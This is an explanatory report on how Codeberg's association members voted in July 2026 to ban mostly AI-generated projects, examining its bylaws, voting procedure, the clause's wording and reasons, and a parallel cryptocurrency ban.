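# How Codeberg's members voted in July 2026 to ban mostly AI-generated projects

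## Codeberg, its association and the vote in brief

Codeberg is a website where software developers store, publish and work together on code. A nonprofit association in Berlin, Codeberg e.V., owns and runs it. In July 2026 the association's active members voted 358 to 144, with 14 abstentions, to bar projects that mostly consist of code written by generative AI. The rule applies to all of the site's users, most of whom had no vote.

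### What a code host offers

Developers call a website of this kind a code host, or a forge. It stores each project in a repository, which contains the project's files and a record of every change made to them. Codeberg's repositories use Git, a program that keeps this record and lets many people edit copies of the same files and merge their edits. Code hosts also provide tools for working together. Codeberg lists issue tracking (a public list of bugs and requests), wikis, code reviews and release downloads among its features. It also hosts simple web pages for projects and a service for translating software into other languages.

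A pull request is a proposed change to a text or program. The host shows its exact wording publicly so that others can comment before someone with the authority to do so accepts or rejects it. Programmers use pull requests mainly for code, but Codeberg also uses them to change its own rules. Its Terms of Use, which every user accepts, are kept in a public repository, and new clauses are proposed there as pull requests.

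Codeberg also offers CI/CD, which automatically builds, tests and releases software on the host's machines. Every run uses computing time and every release disk space, so a very busy project costs the host money even if nobody downloads it.

The site exists for free and open-source software, whose licence lets anyone use, study, change and share the code. Codeberg's *Frequently Asked Questions* ties this limit to the association's mission of advancing free content and free software. Codeberg was therefore never open to every kind of project, and its members had adjusted the limits before. Until 2025 the Terms of Use accepted only licences approved by the Free Software Foundation or the Open Source Initiative. Late that year, Codeberg told its members that the rule technically excluded blogs and conference slides under a Creative Commons licence, although the site had quietly tolerated both.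 The members' assembly approved a broader wording, which its drafters had published as a pull request. The AI rule later went through much the same process.

A large language model, or LLM, is an AI system that has learned from huge amounts of text and code and can write both on request. A "vibe-coded" project is software written by an LLM, with little human writing or review of the code. The French report *Codeberg, l'alternative à but non lucratif à GitHub* uses the term for projects in which AI produces most or all of an application. The July vote left the meaning of "most" to later interpretation.

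### The website and the association

The website Codeberg.org is run by Codeberg e.V., an association governed by its members. The abbreviation stands for *eingetragener Verein*, a registered association under German law. Anyone can open a free account on the website, but only people who join the association as active members and pay dues can vote. Active members meet in an annual assembly, which elects a supervisory body, the Presidium. The Presidium appoints an Executive Board to handle daily business.

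Codeberg's introductory documentation calls the platform "community-owned" for this reason. It says the founders wanted such a platform because volunteers had written most of the tools of open-source development, yet commercial platforms hosted most of the results, and outsiders could neither see nor control how those platforms ran. It cites the fate of SourceForge, a once-dominant code host, as one to avoid. Codeberg therefore tries to do without commercial or proprietary services.

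Codeberg runs on Forgejo, free software that anyone can install to host code, and the association has supported Forgejo's development since 2022. Codeberg recommends other hosts by name in its documentation and notes there that moving between Forgejo sites is easy. This affects how harsh the AI rule is, because a developer whose project breaks it loses a place on Codeberg and among its users but can continue on another site that runs Forgejo.

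Codeberg is not fully independent of outside companies. On 18 November 2026, NameSilo, the company through which it had registered its web address, suspended codeberg.org. Linuxiac's *Codeberg Domain Suspended by NameSilo, Disrupting Open-Source Projects* (2026) explained that the suspension removed the address from the internet's directory of names, so nobody could use it to reach the site, even if the servers were running. Developers could not fetch code or send changes either. Codeberg considered switching to codeberg.eu but decided against it, partly because every developer would have had to update the addresses stored in their projects. The registrar later restored the name, according to an update to OpenNET's *Домен Git-хостинга Codeberg заблокирован регистратором* (2026). The outage lasted some hours, and heise online's *GitHub-Alternative gesperrt* (2026) traced it to what was apparently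 an email from the United States.

### From 56 members to 1,691

Codeberg began very small, spending about €300 in all of 2019. The table draws on Codeberg's *Monthly Report February 2020* (2020), its members' letter of November 2023 (Codeberg, 2023), the late-2025 letter, and a Codeberg post about the 2026 budget with a newer count of paying members.

| Date | Members | Of these, active (with a vote) | Repositories or projects | Accounts |
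|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | 56 | 45 | 2,468 | 1,953 |
| November 2023 | 401 | 281 | over 100,000 | not given |
| Late 2025 | 1,208 | 786 | over 300,000 | over 200,000 |
| Budget post, before the July 2026 vote | 1,691 | not given | not given | not given |

Membership grew fast, by about 40 per cent between the last two counts alone, but the number of accounts grew much faster. There was one active member for every 43 accounts in early 2020, and one for every 250 or so by late 2025. Accounts are free and many are probably idle, so the later ratio overstates how far people who use the site outnumber members. Still, the voters were a far smaller part of the user base in 2026 than in the association's early days, when 27 votes decided the appointment of a cash auditor.

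The organisation remains small. In late 2025 it ran the site on three servers, one of them donated, with two part-time employees and some volunteers. It has no large sponsor, so rising hardware prices affect it directly. A type of drive that once cost Codeberg €700 had reached €3,700 by July 2026, an increase that the association blamed on demand from AI companies.

Some of the growth came from well-known projects that left GitHub, Microsoft's much larger code host. The Zig programming language project announced its move at the end of November 2025 and complained that GitHub "no longer demonstrates commitment to engineering excellence". The founder of Dillo, a lightweight web browser, left around the same time and objected to GitHub's focus on LLMs. Gentoo, a version of the Linux operating system, announced its presence on Codeberg in February 2026. Its developers cited GitHub's attempts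 to push them into using Copilot, an AI coding assistant.

Gentoo's step prompted discussion in other projects. In *D should follow*, posted to a mailing list for the programming language D, Gandham (2026) took up the copyright question behind much of the unease. Gandham argued that if neither training a model on protected works nor publishing its output can ever count as infringement, somebody could build a model specifically to launder such works.

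The idea that Codeberg had filled up with AI sceptics before anyone proposed a ban is probably partly true, but the evidence is thin. Zig's stated complaint was about the quality of GitHub's engineering, and a project doesn't get a vote by moving its code to Codeberg.

### The sequence in July 2026

The proposal to ban vibe-coded projects was a pull request to change the Terms of Use, number 1253 in the repository that holds the association's rules. Codeberg then put it before the annual assembly. Members discuss proposals live there and vote on them afterwards in their own time.

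The voting period lasted 14 days and ended on 22 July 2026, so it opened on or about 8 July. The announcement that followed, Codeberg's *Protecting our FLOSS commons from LLMs*, gives no date for the assembly or the proposal, but both must have come before about 8 July ("FLOSS" is short for free/libre and open-source software). The pull request numbers give a rough earliest date for the proposal, since the licensing change that members had approved by late 2025 has a lower number, 1219. These limits are not enough to determine how long members had to read and dispute the AI clause.

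The count became public at once. *Codeberg's programmer user base overwhelmingly votes to ban slopcoded projects* (Holwerda, 2026) reported it on 22 July and linked to a comment under the pull request. The association published its announcement a day later, putting turnout at around half of the active members and calling the AI ban the more controversial of two AI motions. By 24 July the Terms of Use included the new clause, next to another that bars cryptocurrency projects.

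Press reports were imprecise about who voted and when. Holwerda's headline credits the decision to Codeberg's "user base", although only members of the association could vote. It's FOSS's *Codeberg Has Drawn a Hard Line on Use of AI* places the voting at the annual assembly itself, in the week of the result. The timing matters for judging the process because members who missed the meeting could still vote for two weeks, without having heard any of the discussion.

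### The promise not to train AI on users' code

The other AI motion, which also passed, concerns the association's own conduct. In it, Codeberg states that the site and its associated services do not use the code or data of projects and users to train LLMs and similar tools, and will not do so in future. The wording covers tools "whose purpose is to create output modelled after their training input", so it is aimed at generative AI and seems to exclude other kinds of machine learning, such as spam filters. As a reason, the association says it considers these technologies incompatible with the responsible creation and upkeep of free software.

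In practice the motion changed little. Codeberg's privacy policy already contained the sentence "We do not want to need your data", and It's FOSS described the vote as turning an existing stance into formal policy. Codeberg is a nonprofit with three servers, hardly enough to train a large model, and OMG! Ubuntu (2026) remarked that it had never been likely to train a model on its users' code.

The motion binds only Codeberg. It does not forbid outsiders from scraping project code (collecting it automatically in bulk) for use in LLMs, although *Codeberg Bans Cryptocurrency And LLM-Generated Code Projects* (Posch, 2026) says members voted to do so. Free licences generally allow anyone, including AI companies, to copy the code, though some attach conditions to its reuse. Posch argues that a site which disallows scraping must also disallow LLM-written code to be consistent. The statement of principle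 links the two motions, but a member could accept it and still think a ban on projects unwise.

Outside collection is still a burden for Codeberg. The association says it is happy for people to download a repository the usual way, with a single Git command. AI companies' crawlers (programs that fetch web pages automatically) instead try to open every page, including every way of filtering a list of issues and every past version of each file. Many of these pages put a heavy load on the database. Administrators have responded with limits and blocks, some of which also hinder legitimate users. Neither the motion on training nor the ban on vibe-coded projects, which covers what users upload, addresses this.

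### What the organisers of such a vote have to settle

Anyone who puts a content rule to a vote has several decisions to make, and one poor decision can undermine the others. They first have to decide who can vote. On Codeberg, the active members could vote, while the rule binds every account holder. The organizers also have to finalize the text before voting opens, because a single word such as "mostly" decides which projects may stay. They have to hold a discussion early enough for objections to change that text, and in a place where the people affected will notice it.

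The organisers must settle how the ballot reaches voters, how long it stays open, what options it offers and whether it is secret. Before the count, they must also know what majority they need and how abstentions affect it. Somebody then has to enforce the result, with some idea of what happens to projects that were on the site before the rule.

A voting body can put much of this on record, as Debian did when it voted on LLM use a few weeks after Codeberg. Debian is the volunteer project behind one of the oldest versions of Linux. Its page for the *General Resolution* (2026) lists when discussion ended, when the ballot opened and closed, to the second (15 to 28 August), the text of the proposal to forbid LLM contributions, and the names of its proposer and the eight people who seconded it.

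## Who could vote and what the bylaws required

Active and honorary members of Codeberg e.V. could vote on the AI rule, but supporting members, who also pay dues, could not. Codeberg's *Bylaws* set these limits, along with what the assembly decides, how much notice members get and what majority a motion needs. The bylaws date from 2018. Panagiotis Vasilopoulos, a Presidium member, last edited the English translation in December 2025, but it is unofficial and only the German text is binding.

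### How to get a vote

Active membership costs at least €24 a year. Supporting membership has the same minimum for individuals, so they pay nothing extra for the right to vote. Pupils, students, pensioners, unemployed people and others with little money can ask for a reduced rate of €12. Anyone may pay more, but § 9 gives each voter one non-transferable vote, so nobody can vote by proxy.

Applicants write to the Executive Board or fill in an online form. The board decides, unless the Presidium objects, and doesn't have to explain a refusal. A rejected applicant can appeal to the assembly, whose decision is final.

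Active and supporting members differ mainly in intention. Under § 3, an active member is a person who wants to take part in the association or in a project it supports. Codeberg recommends supporting membership to people with little time and active membership to contributors to free software, but the bylaws require no proof of any contribution. Active members can normally leave only at the end of the year, while supporting members can leave immediately.

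Alongside its active members, Codeberg had 415 supporting members and seven honorary members in late 2025. Honorary members, whom the assembly appoints for outstanding contributions, can vote and pay no dues. Supporting members made up about a third of the membership and had no vote, though most were individuals who could have had one for the same dues. Under § 4 they may still speak at the assembly and submit requests to it, so a supporting member could have proposed the AI ban or argued against it.

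The bylaws set no waiting period between joining and voting. Under them, somebody who heard about the AI proposal in the spring could have joined to vote on it if the board accepted the application in time, though the association's separate election regulations may set a cut-off date. An organised group could try to pack the electorate at €24 a vote, and the main protection is the board's right to reject applicants without giving reasons. A board could misuse that right to keep opponents out, although the appeal to the assembly makes that harder to do unnoticed.

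Companies can join only as supporting members, without a vote, for at least €100 a year. There were 61 of them in late 2025. The bylaws give no explicit reason for denying them a vote, but their preamble objects to commercial platforms that control the work of volunteers, and when Codeberg presented its 2026 budget, it took pride in being free from pressure from big sponsors or customers. There is also a practical reason, since someone who owned several companies could otherwise cast several votes, undermining "one member, one vote". A company can still seek influence by encouraging its employees to join as individuals.

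Nonprofits that join Codeberg e.V. have no vote either. The Hamburg branch of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, is a member, according to *Codeberg MV im CCCHH* (lilly, 2026), an invitation to follow the 2026 assembly from the club's rooms. As an organisation, the club can only be a supporting member, so its own members would each have to join Codeberg to vote.

### Why the assembly had to decide

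Codeberg's leaders could not have added the AI clause on their own, even if the Presidium had been unanimous. Section 8(1)(g) of the bylaws requires the assembly to approve several sets of rules, including the platform's Terms of Use and privacy policy. The promise not to train AI on users' code was a statement of position, so it presumably fell under the assembly's general power to decide on requests instead.

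The 2025 licensing change had already followed the same process. Its drafters held long discussions with members and people outside the association before the assembly approved the pull request. The letter reporting the approval doesn't include a vote count. Besides making room for blogs and slides, the new wording helped book authors, artists, people hosting public domain material and developers of free games with freely licensed artwork. Codeberg also wanted to depend less on the two outside organisations whose licence lists it had used.

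The 2025 change is a good precedent for the procedure: a public text, a discussion, the assembly's approval and then a change to the Terms. It is a weaker precedent for the substance. In 2025 the assembly mostly allowed things that Codeberg had already quietly tolerated, and nobody with a blog on the site lost anything, whereas the AI clause removed a permission. The bylaws don't distinguish between the two kinds of change, and a simple majority is enough for either.

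Codeberg's practice of voting on pull requests is even older. In 2019, it polled its 38 active members on a pull request that changed the bylaws so that the association could become tax-exempt and issue tax receipts for donations. They approved it by 28 votes to none, with four abstentions. The board then had to see a notary to have the change registered. Changes to the Terms of Use don't require this step, so they are quicker to adopt, but mistakes are also more likely.

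### Notice and deadlines in 2026

According to lilly's notice, the assembly was due to take place on 28 June 2026, mainly online. If it went ahead on that day, the bylaws produce these deadlines:

| Rule in the bylaws | Deadline in 2026 | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Invitation at least six weeks before the assembly, with the agenda and the requests received so far | 17 May | lilly had the date by 7 June |
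| Members' requests at least two weeks before the assembly | 14 June | Codeberg gave no date for the AI motion |
| Assembly "should" meet in the first half of the year | 30 June | Planned for 28 June |
| Voting papers at least two weeks before a remote vote closes | 8 July | Voting opened on or about 8 July |
| Minutes to members within four weeks of the assembly | 26 July | No duty to publish them |

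The assembly was therefore on time by two days, and only the ballot fell in the second half of the year. This was late by Codeberg's standards. Codeberg (2023) set the 2023 assembly for 21 May, and a new-year letter from Codeberg once expected a meeting around March or April. A delay into July would probably not have mattered much legally, because "should" is a weak requirement and the bylaws contain no consequence for missing the date.

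The ballot lasted 14 days, exactly matching the two-week rule for voting papers. If the papers went out with the ballots and some emails were sent a day late, those members did not get the required notice. However, the rule may not have applied. § 8(3)(c) requires remote voting for elections, changes to the bylaws and requests that touch "the rights or obligations of members". The AI clause restricts members in the same way as everyone else who uses the website, without changing their rights or obligations within the association. On a narrow reading, Codeberg therefore did not have to offer the remote vote.

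Codeberg needed some legal basis for keeping the ballot open for two weeks after the meeting, which made it close to a postal vote. Fest (2026) explains in *Einheit 17*, a set of lecture slides on German association law, that the Civil Code allows members to decide without a meeting if they all agree to the resolution in writing. Because 144 people voted against the resolution, the ballot could hardly have been valid under that provision. But associations may write different rules for themselves, and Codeberg has done so in § 8(3)(c) and in § 8(4), which lets the election regulations determine when members can decide remotely without a meeting. The online assembly itself has a clearer legal basis. Fest notes that a board cannot call a purely virtual meeting without an earlier resolution of the members, and Codeberg's bylaws make the online assembly the normal form.

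The weakest point in these rules is that they guarantee little time to read a proposal. The six weeks' notice covers only requests that arrive before the invitation goes out. A member can submit a request up to two weeks before the assembly, and § 8(2) does not require anyone to circulate it at that point. Under § 8(5), the assembly can even take up later requests as urgent. In the worst case, a voter might first learn of a proposal at the assembly or from the voting papers.

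German law is stricter by default. Under § 32 of the Civil Code, translated in *Chapter 1. General provisions*, a resolution is valid only if its subject was stated "when the meeting is convened". *Hybride und virtuelle Versammlungen*, a VIBSS guide for German sports clubs, points out that bylaws may replace this rule too. The rule matters here only if the AI motion was not already in the invitation. Even then, the motion would not automatically have been void, and its validity would have depended on Codeberg's own clauses about late and urgent requests.

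Outsiders cannot tell which of these happened. The bylaws entitle only members to the invitation and the minutes, and Codeberg left details about the assembly out of the public version of its members' letter. The pull request is public, but its date does not show when the Executive Board received the motion or whether the invitation mentioned it. There is no evidence that Codeberg missed a deadline, but outsiders cannot confirm that it met them all. Codeberg could easily fix this by publishing its invitations and minutes, as it began doing with its previously members-only budgets after a discussion at an assembly.

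Codeberg had added the new clause to its Terms of Use by 24 July, before the period for disputing the minutes of the 28 June assembly could have ended. Under § 8(7), an assembly's minutes become valid only if four weeks pass after their publication without an objection from a Presidium member, the chair of the meeting or a tenth of those who attended. The earliest that period could have ended was 26 July. Codeberg probably broke no rule, because the provision concerns the record of the decisions and doesn't postpone the decisions themselves.

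### The majority

The assembly decides by simple majority, and a tie counts as a rejection. Under § 9(2), any assembly that the Presidium has properly called can take decisions, however few members attend. Turnout was around half, but the ban would have been just as valid if only a few dozen people had voted and a majority of them had supported it.

The translated bylaws do not specify whether a "simple majority" in the assembly means a majority of the members present or of the votes cast, which can change a result. Lumer, writing for sports clubs in the Rheinhessen region, gives the example of a meeting with ten members present. If the bylaws count everyone present, a motion needs six votes in favour, and an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. If they count only the votes cast, abstentions are ignored and fewer than six votes in favour can be enough. The Civil Code uses votes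 cast, and Fest cites a ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice that abstentions are not counted. Codeberg's bylaws state this rule for the Presidium but not for the assembly, so the legal default presumably applies there.

The AI rule passed whether or not abstentions are counted. The 358 votes in favour were about 71 per cent of the 502 votes for or against, and about 69 per cent if the 14 abstentions are included.

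Both figures also exceed the two-thirds majority that § 9(4) requires for changing the bylaws or dissolving the association. The AI rule did not need that majority because it changed only the Terms of Use. For a bylaw change, the Presidium would also have had to attach the old and new wording to the invitation, six weeks ahead. The rules for a Terms change do not guarantee members time to read the text. An association that expects a hostile reaction to a new content rule could follow the stricter procedure voluntarily, though this would add a few weeks.

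### Members deciding for all users

The assembly gives power to Codeberg's active members, as Codeberg said after the AI vote. The bylaws do not apply to people who only have an account, so Codeberg was inaccurate when it told its members in late 2025 that the assembly guarantees that "the matters of the association are in the hands of its users".

Limiting the binding vote to members is reasonable. One person can open many accounts, so a ballot of all accounts would be easy to rig. Members have to give the association a postal address and pay dues, which ties each vote much more firmly to a real person. They also help pay for the servers, and part of the argument for the ban was that large projects with hardly any users were using up donated money. Membership is open to almost anyone who can pay €24, or €12 on a low income.

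That last argument is weaker than it looks. A developer who hosts a project on Codeberg has little reason to join the association until a rule threatens the project, and by then it may be too late to get a vote. Members normally pay dues by direct debit, or by bank transfer on request, which is easier with a European bank account. Until 2025, everyone on the Presidium and the Executive Board was German. The electorate was not necessarily as lopsided, but people who use the site from other continents are probably underrepresented in it. They may have more at stake than a member who has no project there.

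The programmer Armin Ronacher accepts in *Codeberg Divides* (2026) that Codeberg was within its rights and that its democratic process produced the result. But he does not need a code host to be democratic, and cares more that it is predictable and fairly neutral towards the open-source software on it. He argues that a democratic host without a clear constitution can be less predictable and less neutral than a company.

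Ronacher wants a limit on what any majority can do. Giving every user a vote would not provide one, since a majority of 200,000 account holders can be as unpredictable as a majority of several hundred members. Codeberg's bylaws fix the association's purpose of promoting free software and free content, and members cannot change that by a simple majority. But the bylaws do not guarantee hosting for any project, even one under a free licence. Codeberg could add such a guarantee, which the two-thirds rule would then protect. This would make hosting more predictable, though it would not necessarily have stopped the AI ban, which received more than two thirds of the votes.

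An easier improvement would be to ask users for their views without giving them a binding vote. Codeberg can email all its users, as it did in 2025 about its new privacy policy. An email about the AI proposal several weeks before the ballot, with a link to the pull request or to an advisory poll, would not have required a change to the bylaws. It would also have given users who felt strongly a chance to apply for membership in time to vote.

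## How the proposal was written and discussed

The AI rule reached Codeberg's members as pull request 1253 in the public "org" repository, where the association keeps its bylaws and Terms of Use (ToU). A user of the Privacy Guides forum quoted its title, "Proposal Assembly 2026: ToU extension to prohibit LLM-extrusions", in the thread *Codeberg to disallow Cryptocurrency projects*. "Extrusion" is a mocking word for AI output that likens it to plastic squeezed through a nozzle. Anyone could read the pull request, but members also discussed the proposal in a members-only forum.

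### From draft to final text

Codeberg's announcement doesn't name the person who proposed the AI clause. The blogger マリウス, in *I Regret Migrating to Codeberg*, dates the clause to 29 June 2026 and a second one, against cryptocurrency projects, to 2 July. These dates seem to conflict with lilly's notice, which scheduled the assembly for 28 June. If members met that day, both texts may have become public only after the meeting that was supposed to discuss them. The assembly may also have taken place later than planned, or the dates may refer to a last edit. If the dates are right, the public could read the final AI clause for about nine days before voting opened, and the cryptocurrency clause for about six.

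According to one member's later comment on an online forum, each proposal at the assembly got a short presentation and a few minutes of questions. The text was already final, so members could ask what it meant but could not change it. This member asked about the server load that the presenters had mentioned, wanting to know whether generated projects on the site were themselves a burden, but worded the question badly and got an answer about bots that scrape Codeberg. The member thought the comments under the pull request were a better place for discussion and wondered how many voters had seen only the email with the ballot.

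That is only one person's recollection, but it fits a reply under the cryptocurrency proposal, whose author refused to change the wording because the text had already gone out for voting. Codeberg describes proposals as "discussed live" at the assembly, which can still change the votes of members who attend, even if the text is fixed.

The closed forum annoyed Theo, a programmer with a YouTube channel who had moved to Codeberg a few weeks earlier and donated thousands of dollars. *Codeberg bans vibe-coded projects and Theo regrets donating*, a written summary of his video, also includes Codeberg's answer that volunteers have no capacity to publish ongoing discussions and that anyone who wants to influence policy can join. A member of the Presidium compared the closed discussion to a novelist's draft or a lawmaker's unfinished bill, which the public can't read either. Theo pointed out that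 Linux kernel developers argue on public mailing lists.

The comparison with a bill is a reasonable argument for keeping early drafts private, since people write more freely when nobody is quoting them. But parliaments publish bills while members can still amend them. If the AI clause was final by the time of the assembly, and the pull request appeared around then, outsiders could read the clause but had almost no chance to improve it.

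It is unclear whether comments changed the clause. Its second sentence starts with "Such projects having an unclear copyright status" and continues with "and furthermore have", which is ungrammatical. The mistake is easy to notice, so either nobody edited the text closely or someone noticed it too late to fix.

### What the clause forbids

Under the clause, users "must not share projects that mostly consist of code written by" generative AI tools. It applies to whole projects, so a program written by people can include a patch from an LLM. But developers often split a project across several repositories. If one repository holds a hand-written program and another holds its generated test suite, the outcome could depend on whether moderators count them together or separately.

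The word "mostly" is the bigger problem. *Codeberg bans mostly-LLM-generated and crypto projects* summarises a video in which the programmer ThePrimeagen asked whether it meant 51 per cent or just the largest share. He worried about projects that began entirely by hand and now rely more and more on lightly edited LLM output, and named the terminal program Ghostty as one that would be uncomfortably close to the limit. Ronacher could not assign percentages of authorship to his recent projects.

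The clause contains no measure of how much of a project is AI-generated, so even a developer with perfect records would not know what to count. If somebody writes 10,000 lines over five years and then has an LLM add 12,000 lines of tests in an afternoon, most of the project's lines are generated, but a person put in most of the hours and wrote the code that users run.

It also leaves open when a person's edits turn generated code into human-written code. Borisov, in *Codeberg Git Hosting Platform Bans Projects Mostly Written by Generative AI*, points out that there is no exception for code that a human later reviewed. On that reading, a developer who checks and understands every line is in the same position as one who has read none.

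The clause names Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex only as examples, so a model running on the developer's own computer counts too. Experienced programmers use both services, so the rule applies well beyond beginners who ask a chatbot for an app. Codeberg's ballot question used the term "vibe-coded", which brings those beginners to mind. A programmer who carefully reviews Claude's output would probably not call the result vibe-coded, but the clause covers it. Some members may therefore have thought they were voting on a narrower rule than the one they adopted.

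### Copyright and harmful code

The clause justifies the ban on the grounds that projects of this kind have an "unclear copyright status" and that there are "little safeguards to ensure that they do not include harmful code". A developer probably couldn't win an exemption by arguing that a project has neither defect, because the clause attributes both to every mostly generated project.

One of the two worries behind the copyright reason is that generated code may have no owner. In that case, nobody can license it, and copyleft licences, which require changed versions to stay free when people pass them on, become unenforceable. A comment quoted in *Codeberg seems to ban vibecoded Projects; reason might be german copyright law* explains "mostly" by saying that Codeberg wants enough human input in the code to be reasonably sure that the person sharing it owns the copyright under German law.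 This reading is sensible and would give moderators something to look for, but it comes from a forum discussion, and the clause itself doesn't mention human input.

The other worry is that a model may reproduce somebody else's code from its training data. ThePrimeagen considered copyright the strongest argument in the clause, because a project that unknowingly includes copyleft code might have to change its licence. He would have fully supported the rule if copyright had been Codeberg's only argument. Theo found the argument less convincing, and said that anyone who can show a model without internet access reproducing licensed code word for word has a strong lawsuit.

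A threshold of "mostly" suits the worry about ownership much better than the worry about copying, because one copied function is enough to infringe copyright, even in a project that is 95 per cent hand-written. But a lack of ownership is not obviously a reason to reject code. Codeberg broadened its licensing rule in 2025 partly to help people who host public domain material, which also has no owner.

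The argument about harmful code is weaker. ThePrimeagen replied that someone using the name "Jia Tan" hid a backdoor in the compression tool xz before most programmers worked with LLMs, and that LLMs can help to find vulnerabilities. Theo asked his viewers which they would expect to be more secure, a package written by one of the latest models or one written by a below-average programmer, and about 90 per cent chose the model. A poll of one YouTuber's audience is poor evidence about security, but Codeberg offered no evidence for the opposite view, and the clause sets no safeguards for code that people write by hand.

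A better version of the argument is that somebody who has never read a program cannot vouch for it. That is true and would justify requiring human review, but the clause as adopted treats reviewed and unreviewed code the same.

### The reasons published after the vote

Bastian Greshake Tzovaras, Otto Richter and William Zijl wrote Codeberg's announcement, which gives mostly different arguments from those in the clause. The pull request had a third set. According to the summary of Theo's video, the pull request described LLMs as bad for maintainability, trained on scraped data, destructive to the environment and backed by corporations that support war crimes. Theo thought the tone was meant to hurt rather than to inform.

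| Reason for the ban | Where members could meet it before voting | In the announcement afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear copyright | The clause | Only as "license laundering" of copyleft code |
| Few safeguards against harmful code | The clause | No |
| Environmental damage | The pull request | Yes, at length |
| Server load | The presentation at the assembly, and earlier Codeberg posts about crawlers | Yes |
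| Drives rising from €700 to €3,700 | No public record | Yes |
| One-person projects using as much as large ones | No public record | Yes |
| Loss of trust among contributors | No public record | Yes |

Members may have read about the last three in their own forum. But server load is the only practical argument that can be dated with any confidence to before the vote, and the member who asked about it got an answer to a different question. The announcement gives its three authors' case for the ban, so it is not good evidence of why 358 people voted for the ban.

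The practical arguments also differ in how well they support this particular rule. Crawlers will keep loading every page whether or not its code is AI-generated. Expensive drives make all wasted storage more expensive, which is a reason to limit storage for everyone.

The argument about one-person projects fits best. Codeberg sees projects with one developer and practically no users that use as many resources as some of its largest community projects, or more. They test heavily, often publish large release files, and sometimes seem to support more platforms than they have users. Codeberg did not say how many such projects there are or what share of its computing time they take. Theo agreed with this argument completely, and said he would have supported restrictions and donated more if the announcement had opened with such a figure.

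マリウス, who writes all code by hand, objected to Codeberg's wording, saying that most free software has a single author and that its only "community" is the people who report bugs. This is a good objection to treating a community as proof that software deserves hosting. It is a weaker answer to the argument about resources, since a small hand-made tool with no users takes up very few of them.

マリウス suggested that authors declare generated code with a checkbox and that the declared projects move to separate servers, with quotas and possibly fees. Anyone caught making a false declaration would lose their account. This would still depend on honesty, and somebody would have to build and run the separate servers. A quota on storage and CI/CD for every project would be simpler, because a server can measure disk space and computing time but not authorship. Large hand-written projects would then need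 exemptions, which moderators could grant on request.

The rule does little to address the problem of lost trust. Maintainers spend a lot of time reviewing poor LLM-written contributions, people who did their own work face accusations of using an LLM, and others tell their LLMs to hide the traces. Most of this happens in contributions to existing projects, while the rule concerns the makeup of a whole project. The rule may even give people another reason to hide their use of LLMs. Theo blamed the concealment on the kind of hostility he found in Codeberg's texts.

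The announcement's broader complaint is that people now generate single-use programs from scratch when they could have improved a shared one. ThePrimeagen disagreed. He said that most ideas are bad and that a throwaway program is a quick way to find out, whereas he had spent months building a tool by hand, and it came to nothing. He is probably right that such programs are valuable to the people who make them. That doesn't settle whether a donation-funded association should store them, and he accepted that Codeberg need not follow the same norms as GitHub.

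### The cryptocurrency clause

The same assembly dealt with pull request 1254, which bars "content that harms the reputation of Codeberg, such as cryptocurrency related projects". traeai's *Codeberg Bans Cryptocurrency Projects* reproduces the discussion under the pull request and shows the risk of freezing a text before enough people have read it.

A commenter warned that the wording was loose and said that any list of examples should be clearly marked as not exhaustive, for instance by adding "but not limited to". The person who opened the pull request, whose account had owner status, replied that the text had to stay as it was "because it was send out for votes". They added that the Presidium or the board could make small clarifications later, and that the spirit of the vote made the meaning clear anyway.

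After the cryptocurrency clause passed, people disagreed about whether it barred every cryptocurrency project or only those that harm Codeberg's reputation. One developer pointed out that hash functions, digital signatures and peer-to-peer libraries are related to cryptocurrencies in some way. Others noted that the standard library of Zig, one of the best-known projects to have moved to Codeberg, includes the signature method that Bitcoin uses. The developer of DirectDemocracy, a voting app hosted on Codeberg, explained that the app pays citizens a daily income in its own currency, which is designed to lose value so that nobody can speculate with it. This developer had chosen Codeberg for its ethics and did not want to leave.

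A commenter called defnull then said that the rule covers only projects that harm Codeberg's reputation, such as by scamming people, and that cryptocurrency is just an example. Another commenter objected that the pull request was titled "Disallow cryptocurrency projects". The Presidium sided with defnull in its message locking the thread. The objector accepted this but found it bizarre that people had to search a comment thread to learn what a rule meant.

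DirectDemocracy can probably stay if the rule bans only fraudulent cryptocurrency projects, but it has to leave if the rule bans all of them. Members who wanted a complete ban and members who only wanted to keep out fraud could vote for the same sentence, so the result doesn't show which rule the majority preferred. Changing the example to "fraudulent cryptocurrency projects" would have removed the ambiguity.

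Leaving clarifications to the Presidium is also awkward because the bylaws reserve changes to the Terms of Use for the assembly. The Presidium can explain how it understands a sentence, but adding words that widen or narrow the rule is the assembly's job. The Presidium advised unhappy members to propose a reversal at the next assembly, which normally means waiting about a year.

Commenters in the thread said that Codeberg had based its decision on that of SourceHut, a smaller code host that banned cryptocurrency projects in 2022. SourceHut's announcement included safeguards for developers that Codeberg's sentence lacks. DeVault (2022) promised to use discretion, let developers ask for permission or appeal a removal, and gave them two months to move. Projects that only accept donations in cryptocurrency could stay, though SourceHut discouraged the practice.

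### Time to discuss and texts to choose from

KDE e.V., the German association behind the KDE free software community, has solved part of this problem with a fixed timetable. Under its *Rules of Procedures for Online Voting*, a member starts a vote on a decision by emailing the exact and complete proposal to the members' mailing list, and members vote only on what that email contains. They first have two weeks to discuss it, and the proposal fails unless at least two other members declare their support during that time. Voting then normally lasts another two weeks. The result counts only if more than 20 per cent of active members vote yes or no. The discussion can be shorter for some votes, such as those on new members, and the board may change the procedure for a single vote if members ask for it with good reason.

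The KDE rules don't provide for editing a proposal halfway through, but the proposer can withdraw it until the discussion period ends. Somebody who spotted an ambiguity like the one in Codeberg's cryptocurrency clause could ask the proposer to withdraw the text and start again with a better one. The proposer could refuse, but members would at least have heard about the problem before receiving their ballots. The discussion takes place on the members' list, so it doesn't help users who have not joined.

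Codeberg could have held a two-week comment period without delaying anything. If the AI clause had gone out with the invitations, which were due by 17 May, comments would have closed on 31 May. The proposers would then have had two weeks to revise the clause before the deadline for requests.

Users could have taken part in that discussion too. マリウス learned of the new rules from a banner at the top of the site after they were settled, and would have preferred a banner linking to a discussion or poll while Codeberg was still deciding. Codeberg might have regretted doing so, because public threads attract angry crowds. The Presidium locked the cryptocurrency discussion over what it believed was a campaign by visitors from other sites, and the discussion of the AI proposal ended similarly, with people being sent to a chat room. But the angry commenters did find the ambiguity, and their complaints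 could have led to a better sentence if they had come before the vote.

That August, SourceHut consulted its users in a public discussion about limiting or prohibiting LLM use. About a week later, SourceHut (2026) announced that it would change its terms. Its users had no vote, but they could object before the decision.

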